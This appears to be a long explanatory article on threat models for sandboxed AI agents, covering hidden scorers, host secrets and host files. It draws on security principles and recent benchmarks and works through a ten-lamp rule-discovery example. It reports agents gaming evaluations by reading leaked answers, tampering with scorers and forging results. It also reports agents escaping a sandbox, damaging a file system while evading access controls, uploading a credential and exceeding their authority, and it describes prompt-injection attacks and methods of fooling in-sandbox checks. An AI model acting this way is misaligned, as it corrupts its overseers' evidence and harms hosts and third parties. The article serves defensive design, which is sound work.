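# Threat models for sandboxing AI agents: hidden evaluation rules, host secrets and the host filesystem

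## What does a threat model for a sandboxed agent state?

A threat model is a written statement of what a defence protects, from whom, at which boundary, and what it leaves out. A sandbox for an AI agent commonly needs to protect three things: the hidden answer or scorer an experiment depends on, the secrets of the machine and the people who run it, and the files outside the agent's directory.

An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, such as a shell or a file editor. The model proposes a command, a program called the *harness* runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and proposes the next command. The harness also records what happens. A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts what the agent's processes can read, write and reach over a network, and what resources they can use. The *workspace* is the directory inside the sandbox where the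 operators intend the agent to read and write. The *host* is the machine, including its software, that runs the sandbox. If the agent's work is graded, a *scorer* (code, tests or another model) turns its submission into a result.

Two recent benchmarks show how these parts fit together, and both aim to keep the grading material away from the agent. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which covers coding, office and security tasks, each trial runs in an isolated container and the agent sees only the workspace that the task declares. The benchmark brings in the grading material only after the agent has stopped. In *SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-checked software, the agent never sees the scorer or reaches the machine that runs it.

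### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

Operating systems have confined untrusted programs for decades, and most of the mechanisms they use also work for agents. Deciding what to permit is the harder part. A phone app has a developer, a more or less fixed purpose, and a list of permissions the developer wrote in advance. An agent has none of these, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the task can change halfway through, and the agent works out its own steps.

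An agent that gets stuck may also explore its environment by listing directories, reading configuration files and trying other tools, whereas an ordinary program opens the files its programmer named. Training can strengthen this habit. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that training had reinforced some agents' habit of searching the environment for hidden files and evaluation code. In July 2026, those agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after shared infrastructure failed to keep the sandboxes closed as assumed.

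Much of what agents do beyond their instructions is mundane. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, most of them on the layer between agents and the operating system. One of these papers found that agents took harmless actions nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed such actions.

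The unpredictability of agents is an argument for giving a sandboxed experiment a fixed boundary. Operators can't list everything an agent might try, but they know the task beforehand and can list every file and address it needs to reach. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) instead concludes from this unpredictability that static policies and fixed trust boundaries are insufficient for agents. That is fair for an office assistant whose rightful permissions change with every request, but it seems too strong for a sandboxed experiment.

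*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar position. It treats the model as an untrusted component, assumes nothing about its behaviour, and asks for a security argument that holds whichever model is running. Rashidi gives two reasons for this approach. Even a perfectly well-behaved model can run a dangerous command if nothing around it prevents that, and an attacker who has manipulated the model gains nothing if the layer below blocks the action.

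### Confinement, least privilege and complete mediation

The underlying problem is half a century older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives data to a borrowed program, which he called a service. He named the problem of ensuring that the service passes nothing on to its owner the *confinement problem*. He assumed that it was already known how to stop a program from reading or changing data without authorisation. Even then, the service could harm the customer by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data. Bad performance leaves wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

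Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. This suffices, but he thought it quite impractical because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. Confinement then depends heavily on the trusted programs, and Lampson warned that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write because information can also escape through covert channels. These are effects, such as system load, that were not designed to carry messages.

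Lampson explicitly set aside the reverse problem, in which the service must protect its own private data from the customer. An experiment with a hidden answer raises this problem because the agent must be able to query the service that holds the answer without being able to inspect its contents.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines two terms that still apply. Confinement lets a borrowed program access data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Complete isolation separates parties into compartments between which no information or control can flow. A useful agent cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive a task and return an answer. Its sandbox therefore always has openings, and the threat model has to account for each of them.

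Two of the principles in the 1975 paper matter most here. *Least privilege* means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every request across the boundary. The *reference monitor* is the component that checks each request against the policy.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but that complete mediation had failed to thrive. Among the eleven real attacks on agents that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, at least six involved a breach of least privilege and three a gap in mediation. Those attacks were chosen as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs. Still, a neglected gap probably does more harm with an agent than with an ordinary program,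 because an agent can keep trying different ways to get through.

Researchers disagree about where least privilege should apply. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, includes a checklist that recommends giving the agent only the capabilities its task requires, not running it as root (the unrestricted administrator account) by default, keeping the host's control sockets out of its environment, and reviewing the grants task by task. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system for training groups of agents, gives its agents a root shell. The shell runs inside gVisor, a software layer that handles the sandbox's system calls in place of the host's kernel, and the reference answers stay on a server outside the sandbox.

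Both positions are defensible. A root shell inside the sandbox does not automatically give the agent control over the host, but it does give the agent control over every check that runs inside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* concedes that a determined agent could make such checks report a clean state. The remaining evidence would then be the log of tool calls, which the system keeps outside the sandbox.

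### The parts of a threat model

An *asset* is something the defence is meant to protect. The *adversary* is the actor it is meant to protect against, described by its goal, knowledge and capabilities. The adversary need not be malicious. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full privileges inside the sandbox, whether it is following a planted instruction or making a mistake of its own.

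A *trust boundary* is where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the operators trust differently. It deserves attention because incidents cluster where data or authority crosses from one component to another, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) observes of its own field.

The *trusted base* is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it consists of the host's operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the reference monitor. The agent's tools are outside it, except any part that enforcement depends on. A *control* is a measure that protects an asset at a boundary, such as a rule that blocks *egress* (outbound network traffic). An *exclusion* is an attack or failure that the threat model lists but does not defend against.

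A threat model can be short. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes a kit for evaluating small coding agents, states its threat model in three sentences. The adversary is the code that the agent writes. This code may try to read host files or other jobs, reach the network, exhaust the host's resources, forge its verdict or outlive its job. Kernel exploits, which attack the core of the operating system, are out of scope.

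This threat model is better than many longer ones because somebody can write a test for each thing the code may try. It lacks an explicit trusted base, so the reader has to infer one from the exclusion. Whoever leaves out kernel exploits is trusting the kernel. The exclusion and the trusted base largely record the same decision, but it helps to write both because people argue about exclusions and tend to forget what they have trusted.

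One threat model may test a boundary that another assumes is secure. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests the boundary between container and host. The attacker already runs code inside the container and knows that the objective is to escape, but does not know which weakness is present. Success is defined as reading a host file outside the container. The threat model excludes hardware side channels, escapes from virtual machines and persuasion of human operators.

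### Six fields for one threat, and two ways to fail

A list of assets and boundaries is still too coarse to check. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, break it into single threats, each with six fields:

τ = (α, π, B_viol, X_target, Y_impact, V_ctrl)

In plain words, these are:

- the actor, with its goal, knowledge and capability (α);
- the path it takes (π);
- the boundary it violates (B_viol);
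- the component it hits (X_target);
- the consequence (Y_impact);
- the control record, meaning the control, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains (V_ctrl).

One threat model entry covers a misaligned or malicious system under test. This actor knows the task and has access to tools. It can act across the boundary between itself and the sandbox through the browser, files or shell. Its targets include the records of its actions, and the consequences include a misleading score and exposed data. The control record lists red-team tasks with limited permissions, egress tests and replay of the tool calls. The remaining risk is that the agent gets around the policy over a long run.

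The control record is the field people are most likely to leave blank. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence that the control was active during the run. A firewall rule in a configuration file does not meet that standard if nobody recorded whether the firewall was on.

They also separate two kinds of failure. In a *containment breach*, the agent causes harm outside the sandbox by damaging something, moving into other systems or leaking data. In *evidentiary corruption*, the apparatus or its record changes so that the experiment supports a false conclusion. This can happen without any damage outside the sandbox, but somebody may act on the false conclusion.

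Their account of corrupted evidence has a small piece of mathematics behind it. Each claim D depends on a set of relevant dimensions Rel(D), such as how complete the observations are or how well the containment held. Each dimension d gets a grade e(d), from absent through weak and moderate to strong. The claim can be no stronger than its worst grade:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D)

Let ê(d) be the grade that a reviewer would infer from a corrupted record. False assurance arises when the minimum of ê is higher than the minimum of e. Suppose the claim "the agent worked out the answer" depends on a complete action log, which is strong, and on isolation of the answer, which is weak because the agent could reach a copy. The claim is therefore weak, and adding to the log would not strengthen it. But if the record doesn't show the copy, the reviewer will grade both isolation and the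 claim as strong.

Singh and colleagues describe corruption as a change to the environment, the tests, the measurements or the records. An agent that only reads a leaked answer may change none of these, so the leak doesn't quite fit the definition. For practical purposes it still belongs with corrupted evidence, because the experiment is no longer the one the operators think they ran.

### Which way each loss runs

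The three assets fail in different directions, and a control that faces one way may do nothing for the others.

| Asset | Flow to prevent | Kind of failure | What the operators would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | In to the agent | Corrupted evidence | Often nothing: the answer is correct |
| Secrets of the host and its operators | Out of the sandbox | Containment breach | Often nothing: the original is still in place |
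| Files outside the workspace | Writes from the agent to the host | Containment breach | Perhaps a changed or missing file |

The top row describes the reverse of Lampson's observation. His dissatisfied customer could complain about wrong outputs, but an agent that uses a leaked rule produces right ones. To protect the scorer, the operators must prevent the agent from reading what they withhold and from changing the code or records that determine its score.

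Published threat models usually cover only some of the rows. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis draws two boundaries. The southern one protects the host from the sandbox, and the northern one keeps data in the sandbox from leaving for the internet and protects outsiders from the agent. Neither boundary covers hidden rules, and *SideKernel* doesn't need to cover them because it serves developers at work, who have no answer to hide. Anyone who uses this threat model for an experiment has to add a row for the hidden rule.

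Even for a single asset, the operators have to decide when it counts as lost. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of attacks through text that the agent reads, allows the agent to read a synthetic secret because agents legitimately read configuration files. The study counts the secret as lost when it reaches either of two monitored destinations, one approved and one not. It also counts as harm any contact with the unapproved destination and any protected file that the agent adds or modifies. The rule implemented in the study checks a request's destination but not its contents, so it cannot by itself stop the agent from sending the secret to an approved address. If the agent doesn't need the secret at all, it is simpler to count reading it as the loss.

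### An illustration: the rule experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether an agent can discover a hidden rule by experiment. The rule is a selection from a row of ten lamps, anything from none to all ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. In each query, the agent submits a pattern of lamps that are on or off to an *oracle*, a small program that stores the rule. The oracle returns yes if an odd number of the lamps in the rule are on, and no otherwise. The agent must name the rule after at most twelve queries.

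Ten queries are enough to identify the rule, because an agent that lights one lamp at a time learns from each answer whether that lamp belongs to the selection. Fewer than ten cannot guarantee success. There are at most 2ᵏ different sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so an agent that relies on the answers alone can be right about at most 2ᵏ of the 1,024 rules. If the laboratory draws the rule at random, the agent's chance of success is at most 2ᵏ/1,024, which is about 0.1% with no queries and 0.8% with three.

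The threat model should mention these answers because they are a permitted flow of information about the rule. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a real apparatus that also permits such a flow. It tested its oracle's isolation at the start of every run and scanned the agent's output in every cycle for a *canary* (here, a planted marker string), but never found one. Yet the oracle returned one number per cycle, and the paper acknowledges that an agent could reconstruct the hidden weights from those numbers alone over a very long run. In the rule experiment, the agent is meant to use the answers, and the twelve-query limit bounds how much information they can reveal.

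The host also holds other users' home directories and an API key that the harness uses for paid calls to an outside provider's model. The agent has a shell and a file editor.

**Illustration: threat model of the rule experiment**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim at stake | The agent identified the rule from the oracle's answers. |
| Asset: rule and scorer | The agent learns about the rule only through the oracle, in at most twelve yes-or-no answers. It cannot change the scorer or its records. |
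| Asset: secrets | The API key and other users' data never enter the sandbox. The key leaves the host only when the harness authenticates to the model provider. |
| Asset: host files | No process of the agent creates, changes or deletes anything outside the workspace. |
| Adversary | The agent and every program that it writes or starts. Goal: a correct answer by any route. Knowledge: the task, the list of 1,024 rules, the existence of the sandbox. Capability: any command, with full privileges inside the sandbox. |
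| Trust boundaries | Sandbox to host; sandbox to oracle and scorer; sandbox to network; harness to model provider. |
| Trusted base | The host's kernel, the sandbox software, the harness, the oracle and scorer, and the operators' configuration of all of these. |
| Permitted crossings | Tool calls and their outputs; lamp patterns to the oracle and its answers; one final submission. |
| Controls for the rule | The oracle draws a fresh rule for each run and holds it in memory outside the sandbox. The harness counts the queries. The scorer runs outside, after the agent has stopped. |
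| Controls for secrets | Only the harness holds the key. The sandbox has no network connection and no view of other users' directories. |
| Controls for host files | The workspace is a fresh directory, and the only part of the host that the sandbox can write to. |
| Evidence | Before each run a script in the sandbox tries to read a dummy rule file that the operators placed outside, to contact an outside address and to write outside the workspace. All three attempts must fail. The harness keeps its log outside the sandbox. |
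| Exclusions | Unknown flaws in the kernel or sandbox software; information in the timing of the oracle's answers; dishonest operators; physical access to the host. |
| Remaining risk | The script covers only the routes that it tries. |

The entry on secrets is stricter than a ban on network traffic. The model runs at an outside provider, so the experiment depends on the harness sending the provider whatever the agent's commands print. If the agent could read the key, the key would leave the host with the next model call, even if the sandbox's own network connection were blocked.

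To see what the six fields add, suppose that an operator fixed the rule by hand while testing the oracle and left a note of it in the workspace template. The actor is an agent that is trying to find a correct answer and can read every file in the sandbox. The path is the forgotten note, and the boundary lies between the oracle and the sandbox. The target is the experiment's evidence, and the consequence is that an answer the agent looked up counts as a discovery. For the control record, the table lists a fresh rule for each run but requires no evidence that the oracle drew one. The table's boundary tests would all pass, because the note is already inside the sandbox. As further evidence, the laboratory needs a log entry for each draw and a search of the workspace before the agent starts.

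In this case the kernel, the sandbox and the agent all behaved as expected under the threat model. The mistake was made by the people who configured the sandbox, who are part of the trusted base. This gap is common. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on the policy's author being honest and does not address errors in writing the policy.

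## Who or what is the adversary?

In the rule experiment, the adversary is an agent that seeks a correct answer by any route and can run any command inside the sandbox. Other threat models range from a weaker adversary, an agent that means well but makes mistakes, to a stronger one that controls the kernel of its own virtual machine and may be colluding with the host. Operators can trust fewer components as the adversary gets stronger.

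| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge | Starting privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning agent that errs | The user's task, as the agent understands it | The request, which may be ambiguous | The tools and permissions the user granted |
| Score-seeking agent | A high score by any route | The task, plus any trace of the grading it comes across | Reads the workspace, runs tools, writes the files that the scorer grades |
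| Author of planted instructions | The attacker's own, such as stealing data | The kind of material the agent reads | None in the sandbox, but can write something the agent will read |
| Neighbour on shared machines | Its own task, or other people's data | The shared infrastructure | A sandbox or account on the same hardware |
| Hostile agent | Any | Everything visible inside the sandbox | Full control inside the sandbox |
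| Hostile agent and hostile host | Any | Everything visible to the agent or the host | The kernel of the agent's virtual machine and the host's operating system |

The order is rough. Someone who plants instructions starts with no access at all, but borrows whatever access the agent has.

### An agent that means well

The agents in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) are "benign but fallible". They follow their training and instructions but may misread what the user wants, make errors or be manipulated by hostile text. The paper assumes that virtual machines, APIs and workflows function as designed. The danger it considers comes from tools that give the agent more authority than its task requires.

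*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which places an approval step between a coding agent and the effects of its shell commands, also starts from a harmless request. The request may leave its target open, and the agent may go further than the user intended. Scripts in the workspace may do more than their names suggest, so even a sensible-looking command can have effects the agent did not foresee. This threat model assumes that the approver, the rollback mechanism and the container boundary can be trusted, so it can't support a claim that the container confines the agent.

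Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, distinguishes two ways an agent can do damage without meaning harm. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes this to overeagerness, so an agent can move a secret without any hostile purpose.

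### An agent that wants the score

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures it with a set of multi-step tasks and calls the threat *evaluation-mechanic exploitation*. The agent raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the task's setup, the harness, the parsing of submissions or the rules of the workflow.

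The agent in this threat model has ordinary privileges. It can read a workspace, use a shell and Python, and write files that the harness scores, but it has no network access. Its prompt doesn't mention evaluation or monitoring, so it learns about the grading only by exploring while it works. Thaman distinguishes this from *evaluation awareness*, in which a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. An agent can exploit a badly placed answer file without knowing it is in a test.

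Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories:

- using leaked answers or metadata;
- tampering with evaluation code or state;
- skipping required steps and forging their results;
- satisfying the parser or a proxy measure instead of the task;
- tailoring the solution to visible checks;
- disrupting the evaluation.

Keeping the answer out of the sandbox addresses leakage, but several of the other exploits work without it. For instance, an agent can forge evidence that it completed a step if the scorer checks only the format of the evidence.

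A person can have the same goal. Singh and colleagues list the benchmark-gaming submitter as a separate adversary, who exploits public tasks, random seeds or scoring rules, possibly over repeated submissions. A sandbox can't stop the submitter, who works outside it. Singh and colleagues propose controls that include private test sets, leakage audits and independent retests.

An agent that searches for answers to raise its score can also harm the host. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox infrastructure that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that agents searched the platform's own files and communication channels for leftover answers. One agent damaged a file system and forced it to shut down while trying to get around the file access controls. Ordinary commands and execution errors also caused infrastructure failures at DeepSeek,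 without any deliberate attempt at damage.

### Planted instructions and hostile neighbours

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in a web page, file or tool output, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, distinguishes this case from two others by the source of the harmful intent. In the first, the user doesn't realise that a legitimate request will cause harm in the current environment, and in the second, the user intends the harm. In an injection, the user and the request are harmless, and a third party supplies the harmful intent.

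The study writes the attacker's problem as a maximisation. With the agent's complete run written as r, it is:

max over δ of Pr[ g_adv(r) = 1 | I, s₀, c_benign ⊕ δ ]

Here I is the user's instruction, s₀ is the starting state, c_benign is the harmless part of what the agent reads, and δ is the text the attacker adds. g_adv equals 1 if the run achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker chooses only δ, and so cannot influence the run if the defender controls everything the agent reads.

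*ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, specifies an attacker who cannot change the system prompt, the model's weights or the software that runs the agent, but can place hostile content in exactly one channel that the agent may legitimately read. The channel is an email, a web page or a *skill*, which is a package of instructions that extends the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that a malicious content provider need not be a user of the system. It also lists the supply-chain attacker, who compromises a plugin, model or other component that the system depends on.

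A developer's computer exposes the agent to both. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox built from Linux features that need no administrator rights, assumes that a confined process may run code influenced by an attacker or read data an attacker controls. One task may install packages, run tests and execute generated scripts dozens of times a minute, and the agent legitimately needs network access for much of this. The rule experiment gives an outside attacker far fewer openings, because its sandbox has no network connection and its workspace is new. Only the task files and the software the laboratory installed remain. These are still worth checking, but the laboratory can list them all.

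When several agents or customers use the same machines, one of them may be the adversary. Singh and colleagues describe a tenant that can use its access to the shared host, graphics processor, scheduler, storage or network to extract other tenants' data or contaminate their results. They propose isolation tests and a review of the cloud configuration, but operators may still be unable to see how the cloud provider keeps its customers apart.

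Agents may also share a sandbox by design. In *Avalon-M1*, all members of a group share a root shell, so the designers trust nothing inside the sandbox. They rejected one grading arrangement because it would have put agent-controlled code with network access next to the reference answers, on infrastructure that every session shares. In the rule experiment, sharing matters if an agent can reach another run's oracle. Drawing a fresh rule for each run limits the damage, because an agent that learns one run's rule then learns nothing about another's.

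### The insider comparison

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) argues that the right threat model for an agent is an insider threat because of its capability and access, regardless of its intent. An agent working in a company can read secrets and change code, whether it is trying to finish its task or somebody has turned it against its user.

CoSAI separates failures of containment from failures of authority. In its example of an authority failure, an agent booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, but the service didn't check whose reservation the agent could cancel, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the cancellation.

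The insider comparison suits an AI office assistant better than an experimental agent. An employee needs access to some of the company's assets, but the agent in the rule experiment doesn't need access to the host's secrets or files. If it starts with that access, the sandbox is misconfigured. The agent does need to reach the oracle, so isolation can't limit how much it learns from it. The twelve-query limit does that by restricting the agent's authority.

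### A hostile agent with full privileges

The adversary in *SideKernel* is a fully privileged agent, and Prasakis calls the reason for its hostility "immaterial to the threat model".

This argument is strong for containment. If a process deletes a file on the host, the file is gone whether the cause was a mistake or an attack, and a boundary that blocks the deletion works equally well against both.

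SideKernel runs the agent in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. An agent that took over that kernel would still have to break through the program that runs the virtual machine to reach the host.

SideKernel's southern boundary, which faces the host, protects files the user has not shared with the sandbox. SideKernel automatically shares the user's current directory, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there. He also accepts that a hostile agent could offer malicious services to the host through the network ports SideKernel forwards.

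At the northern boundary, which faces the network, the agent may be either the attacker or the target of outsiders. A switch blocks all outbound traffic except to the model provider. The prototype does not log which outside addresses the agent contacted, so its records cannot show where data went. Assuming a fully privileged adversary does not guarantee strong controls at every boundary.

An agent with full privileges may still have limited skill. Two agents may both have root in the same sandbox, but only one can find an unknown flaw in the surrounding software. Prasakis cites the July 2026 incident as a sign of how hard it is to contain powerful agents.

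### When the host may be hostile too

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already broken out of its container. The adversary can run any code in the agent's virtual machine and controls the kernel there. The host's operating system and its *hypervisor*, the software that manages virtual machines, may also be malicious and collude with the agent, for example because the agent has compromised the host too.

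This assumption rules out the usual arrangement, in which software on the host supervises the agent. Airlock uses two *confidential virtual machines*, whose memory the processor protects from the host. One runs the agent. The other, the supervisor, checks the agent's file and network requests against a policy, holds the real credentials and keeps the log. The agent's machine must send its requests to the supervisor because it has no usable network or storage device of its own. It holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests.

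The trusted base consists of the processor, its firmware and the entire supervising machine, including its kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues also trust the user to choose the intended policy. If the supervising machine is compromised, Airlock can no longer enforce the policy or protect the credentials it holds. An outside ledger still preserves the log records it received before the compromise.

The host still controls scheduling, so it can delay or stop the agent. The threat model excludes denial of service, physical attacks, and the misuse of remote services that the policy allows. The design reduces covert channels between the agent and the host but doesn't eliminate them.

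The slowdown seems modest so far. Across twelve tasks, each run six times per configuration, the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Calls to the model took up most of that time. Local processing alone took 33% longer, and adding the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds per task. Abdollahi and colleagues call their measurements an approximation because no commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so they used a board that emulates part of the hardware protection in software.

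In the rule experiment, the host runs the harness, the oracle and the scorer, so whoever controls the host can read the rule from the oracle's memory or change the score. To include a malicious host in its threat model, the laboratory would have to move all three into a supervising machine like Airlock's. That is probably excessive for a puzzle with ten lamps, but less so if the agent has a record of escaping sandboxes.

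### How far can the threat model ignore intent?

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model (one that pursues a goal of its own) as causes of dangerous actions. The defence against all of them is to block the action. But the cause still affected the design of that defence, because Anthropic tuned its classifier, a model that judges proposed actions, to overeagerness and honest mistakes, using examples from its internal tests.

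The classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Unlike a control of this kind, a boundary that makes the host's files unreachable doesn't depend on working out what the user wanted, which is a good reason to prefer one where the task allows it.

Intent also affects where the agent will look. An agent that makes mistakes may damage whatever is near its task. An agent trying to raise its score is likely to look for answers and grading code, and an injected instruction may send it after credentials. Tests of a boundary should include the places an agent would probably look under each plausible goal.

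Task difficulty matters too. Thaman compared standard tasks with harder variants that offered the same opportunities to cheat, and none of the thirteen models cheated less on the harder ones. An evaluation that looked safe with easy tasks may therefore face an adversary more inclined to cheat when the tasks get harder.

To interpret a run, the operators need to know what the agent did and, as far as possible, why. If the agent in the rule experiment used a leaked rule, the run no longer supports the claim that it discovered the rule, whatever its motive. But the laboratory may draw different conclusions about a model that found the rule by accident and one that went looking for it. Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately because a run can have both.

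The evidence about motive is limited. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of the exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, but a stated reason may not be the real one. Actions can also be misread. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a directory but never used the metadata in it.

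Finally, operators and users have to decide how much protection is worth the effort, which depends on how likely they think each adversary is. In Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and about a quarter of those who did not thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Even a defence designed for the strongest adversary does not help users who switch it off. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models act on their own goals in practice, and CoSAI found no inherently malicious agent in the incidents it reviewed. The case for assuming hostility therefore rests mostly on what agents can do and on the damage they have done without malice.

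### Should the agent have root?

Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supports running agents as root or as ordinary users. Bercovich (2026), a contributor and reviewer for the benchmark, acknowledges in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that an agent can cheat more easily as root. He still prefers to give the agent unrestricted access because, in his experience, permission limits make a task harder in an uninteresting way and agents waste time working around them.

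Bercovich argues that a benchmark has to resist cheating whether or not the models under test follow the rules. He warns task authors that the agent can generally read anything they put in the container image, and notes that Terminal Bench copies in its test directory just before the tests run, which keeps the agent from reading them in advance. This doesn't undo changes that a root agent has made to the environment in which the tests run, and he recommends testing against a copy of the original code when a task includes software that the agent could have altered.

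CoSAI recommends an unprivileged user as the default, to minimize what an attacker gains from a compromise. Airlock's assumptions are far more pessimistic, but it also runs its agent container as an unprivileged user, with no way to regain privileges. Abdollahi and colleagues don't count on this for containment, since they assume that the adversary may compromise the kernel anyway, but it is an additional obstacle that is easy to add.

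*Avalon-M1* rejects using an unprivileged user to handle the agents' submissions because, although this would limit what a submitted file can do while it runs, it wouldn't remove an answer the agent had copied into the file. It also rejects checking the sandbox's inspection tools by computing *hashes*, short fingerprints of their contents, because tools in the same sandbox would have to compute them.

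Thaman's results weaken the objection that restrictions waste the agent's effort. In a hardened environment with less file access, protected evaluation paths and stricter checks, the success rate was almost unchanged (82.8%, compared with 83.2% without the hardening). But Thaman tested these measures together and did not isolate the effect of root access. Bercovich's preference is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

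The answer should probably depend on the task. One of Bercovich's own tasks asks the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and set up a web server for remote viewing, which naturally involves administrator rights. The agent in the rule experiment only submits lamp patterns and analyses the answers, so it can run as an ordinary user while the laboratory still designs the outer boundary as if the agent had root.

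## What does a leaked rule or scorer do to a result?

The rule in the ten-lamp experiment counts as an asset because the laboratory can draw a conclusion from a correct answer only if the agent didn't have access to the rule during the run. The rule has no value outside the experiment, and the laboratory could publish it the day after the run without harming anyone.

Suppose one agent always works out the rule from the oracle's answers, and another ignores the answers and guesses. The able agent passes every time and the guesser passes once in 1,024 runs on average, so a pass is very strong evidence of ability. If the rule leaks in 10% of runs and the guesser uses it, the guesser passes about 10.1% of all runs, and a pass is only about ten times as likely from the able agent as from the guesser. Even a leak in 1% of runs cuts that ratio from 1,024 to about 91.

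*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can attack a security benchmark itself, including its stored answers and its scoring. Breaking into the test can be easier than solving it, so the paper argues that the test environment should be more secure than the agent's assigned target. Breaking in can also be easier than solving a puzzle. If the laboratory allowed only three queries, no agent that played fairly could name the rule more than 0.8% of the time, and almost any hole in the sandbox would be an easier route.

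### From ability to score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the inference from a score to an ability into two links. A test has *task validity* if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. It has *outcome validity* if the scorer reports success exactly when the agent has solved the task. Together they form a chain:

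ability ⇔ task solved ⇔ scorer reports a pass

The laboratory sees only the agent's result and wants to know about the ability behind it. In the rule experiment, that ability is working out a rule from yes-or-no answers, and the agent solves the task by naming the right rule.

A leaked rule breaks task validity, because an agent can state the rule without having the ability the task is meant to test. Tampering breaks outcome validity, because the scorer then passes a wrong answer. A leaked scorer can also break outcome validity even if the agent changes nothing, because an agent that has read the test cases can write code that passes them and fails on every other input.

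*Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes leakage, where the agent's action changes what it knows about the answer, from tampering, where the action changes what the scorer does with an answer that is already fixed. Isolation and transcript review help with leakage, but tampering calls for a better-designed scorer.

Contamination from training data happens before the run starts, so no sandbox can undo it. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes four kinds: the model may have seen the test item itself, the documents behind it, the later outcome of an event the item asks about, or so many similar items that it recognises the pattern. Keeping the test set private prevents only the first kind. In the rule experiment, a fresh random draw ensures that the model never saw the rule in training. The model may still have seen many puzzles of this type, in which case a pass reflects practice with them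 more than a general ability to make discoveries.

Secrecy alone doesn't guarantee task validity or outcome validity. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes deliberately impossible requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that, even with nothing leaked, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

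*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published scientific machine-learning results, and it addresses both. The agent cannot access the held-out test data, and a separate agent computes the score with the benchmark's own metric and a standard evaluator. Another agent inspects each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

### How much a leak adds to the score

Let s be the agent's true success rate and q the share of runs in which the answer leaks. Assume that every leak produces a pass and that leaks are independent of whether the agent would have succeeded anyway. The leaked runs contribute q to the reported rate r, and the remaining runs contribute (1 − q)s:

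r = q + (1 − q)s = s + q(1 − s)

With s = 30% and q = 10%, an agent given 100 runs passes all 10 leaked runs and 27 of the other 90. Its reported rate is 37%, which puts it ahead of a rival that scores 34% without any leaks. A leak rate of about 5.7% would have been enough to tie. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also treats this as a fairness problem, because loopholes in effect penalise models that stick to the intended task.

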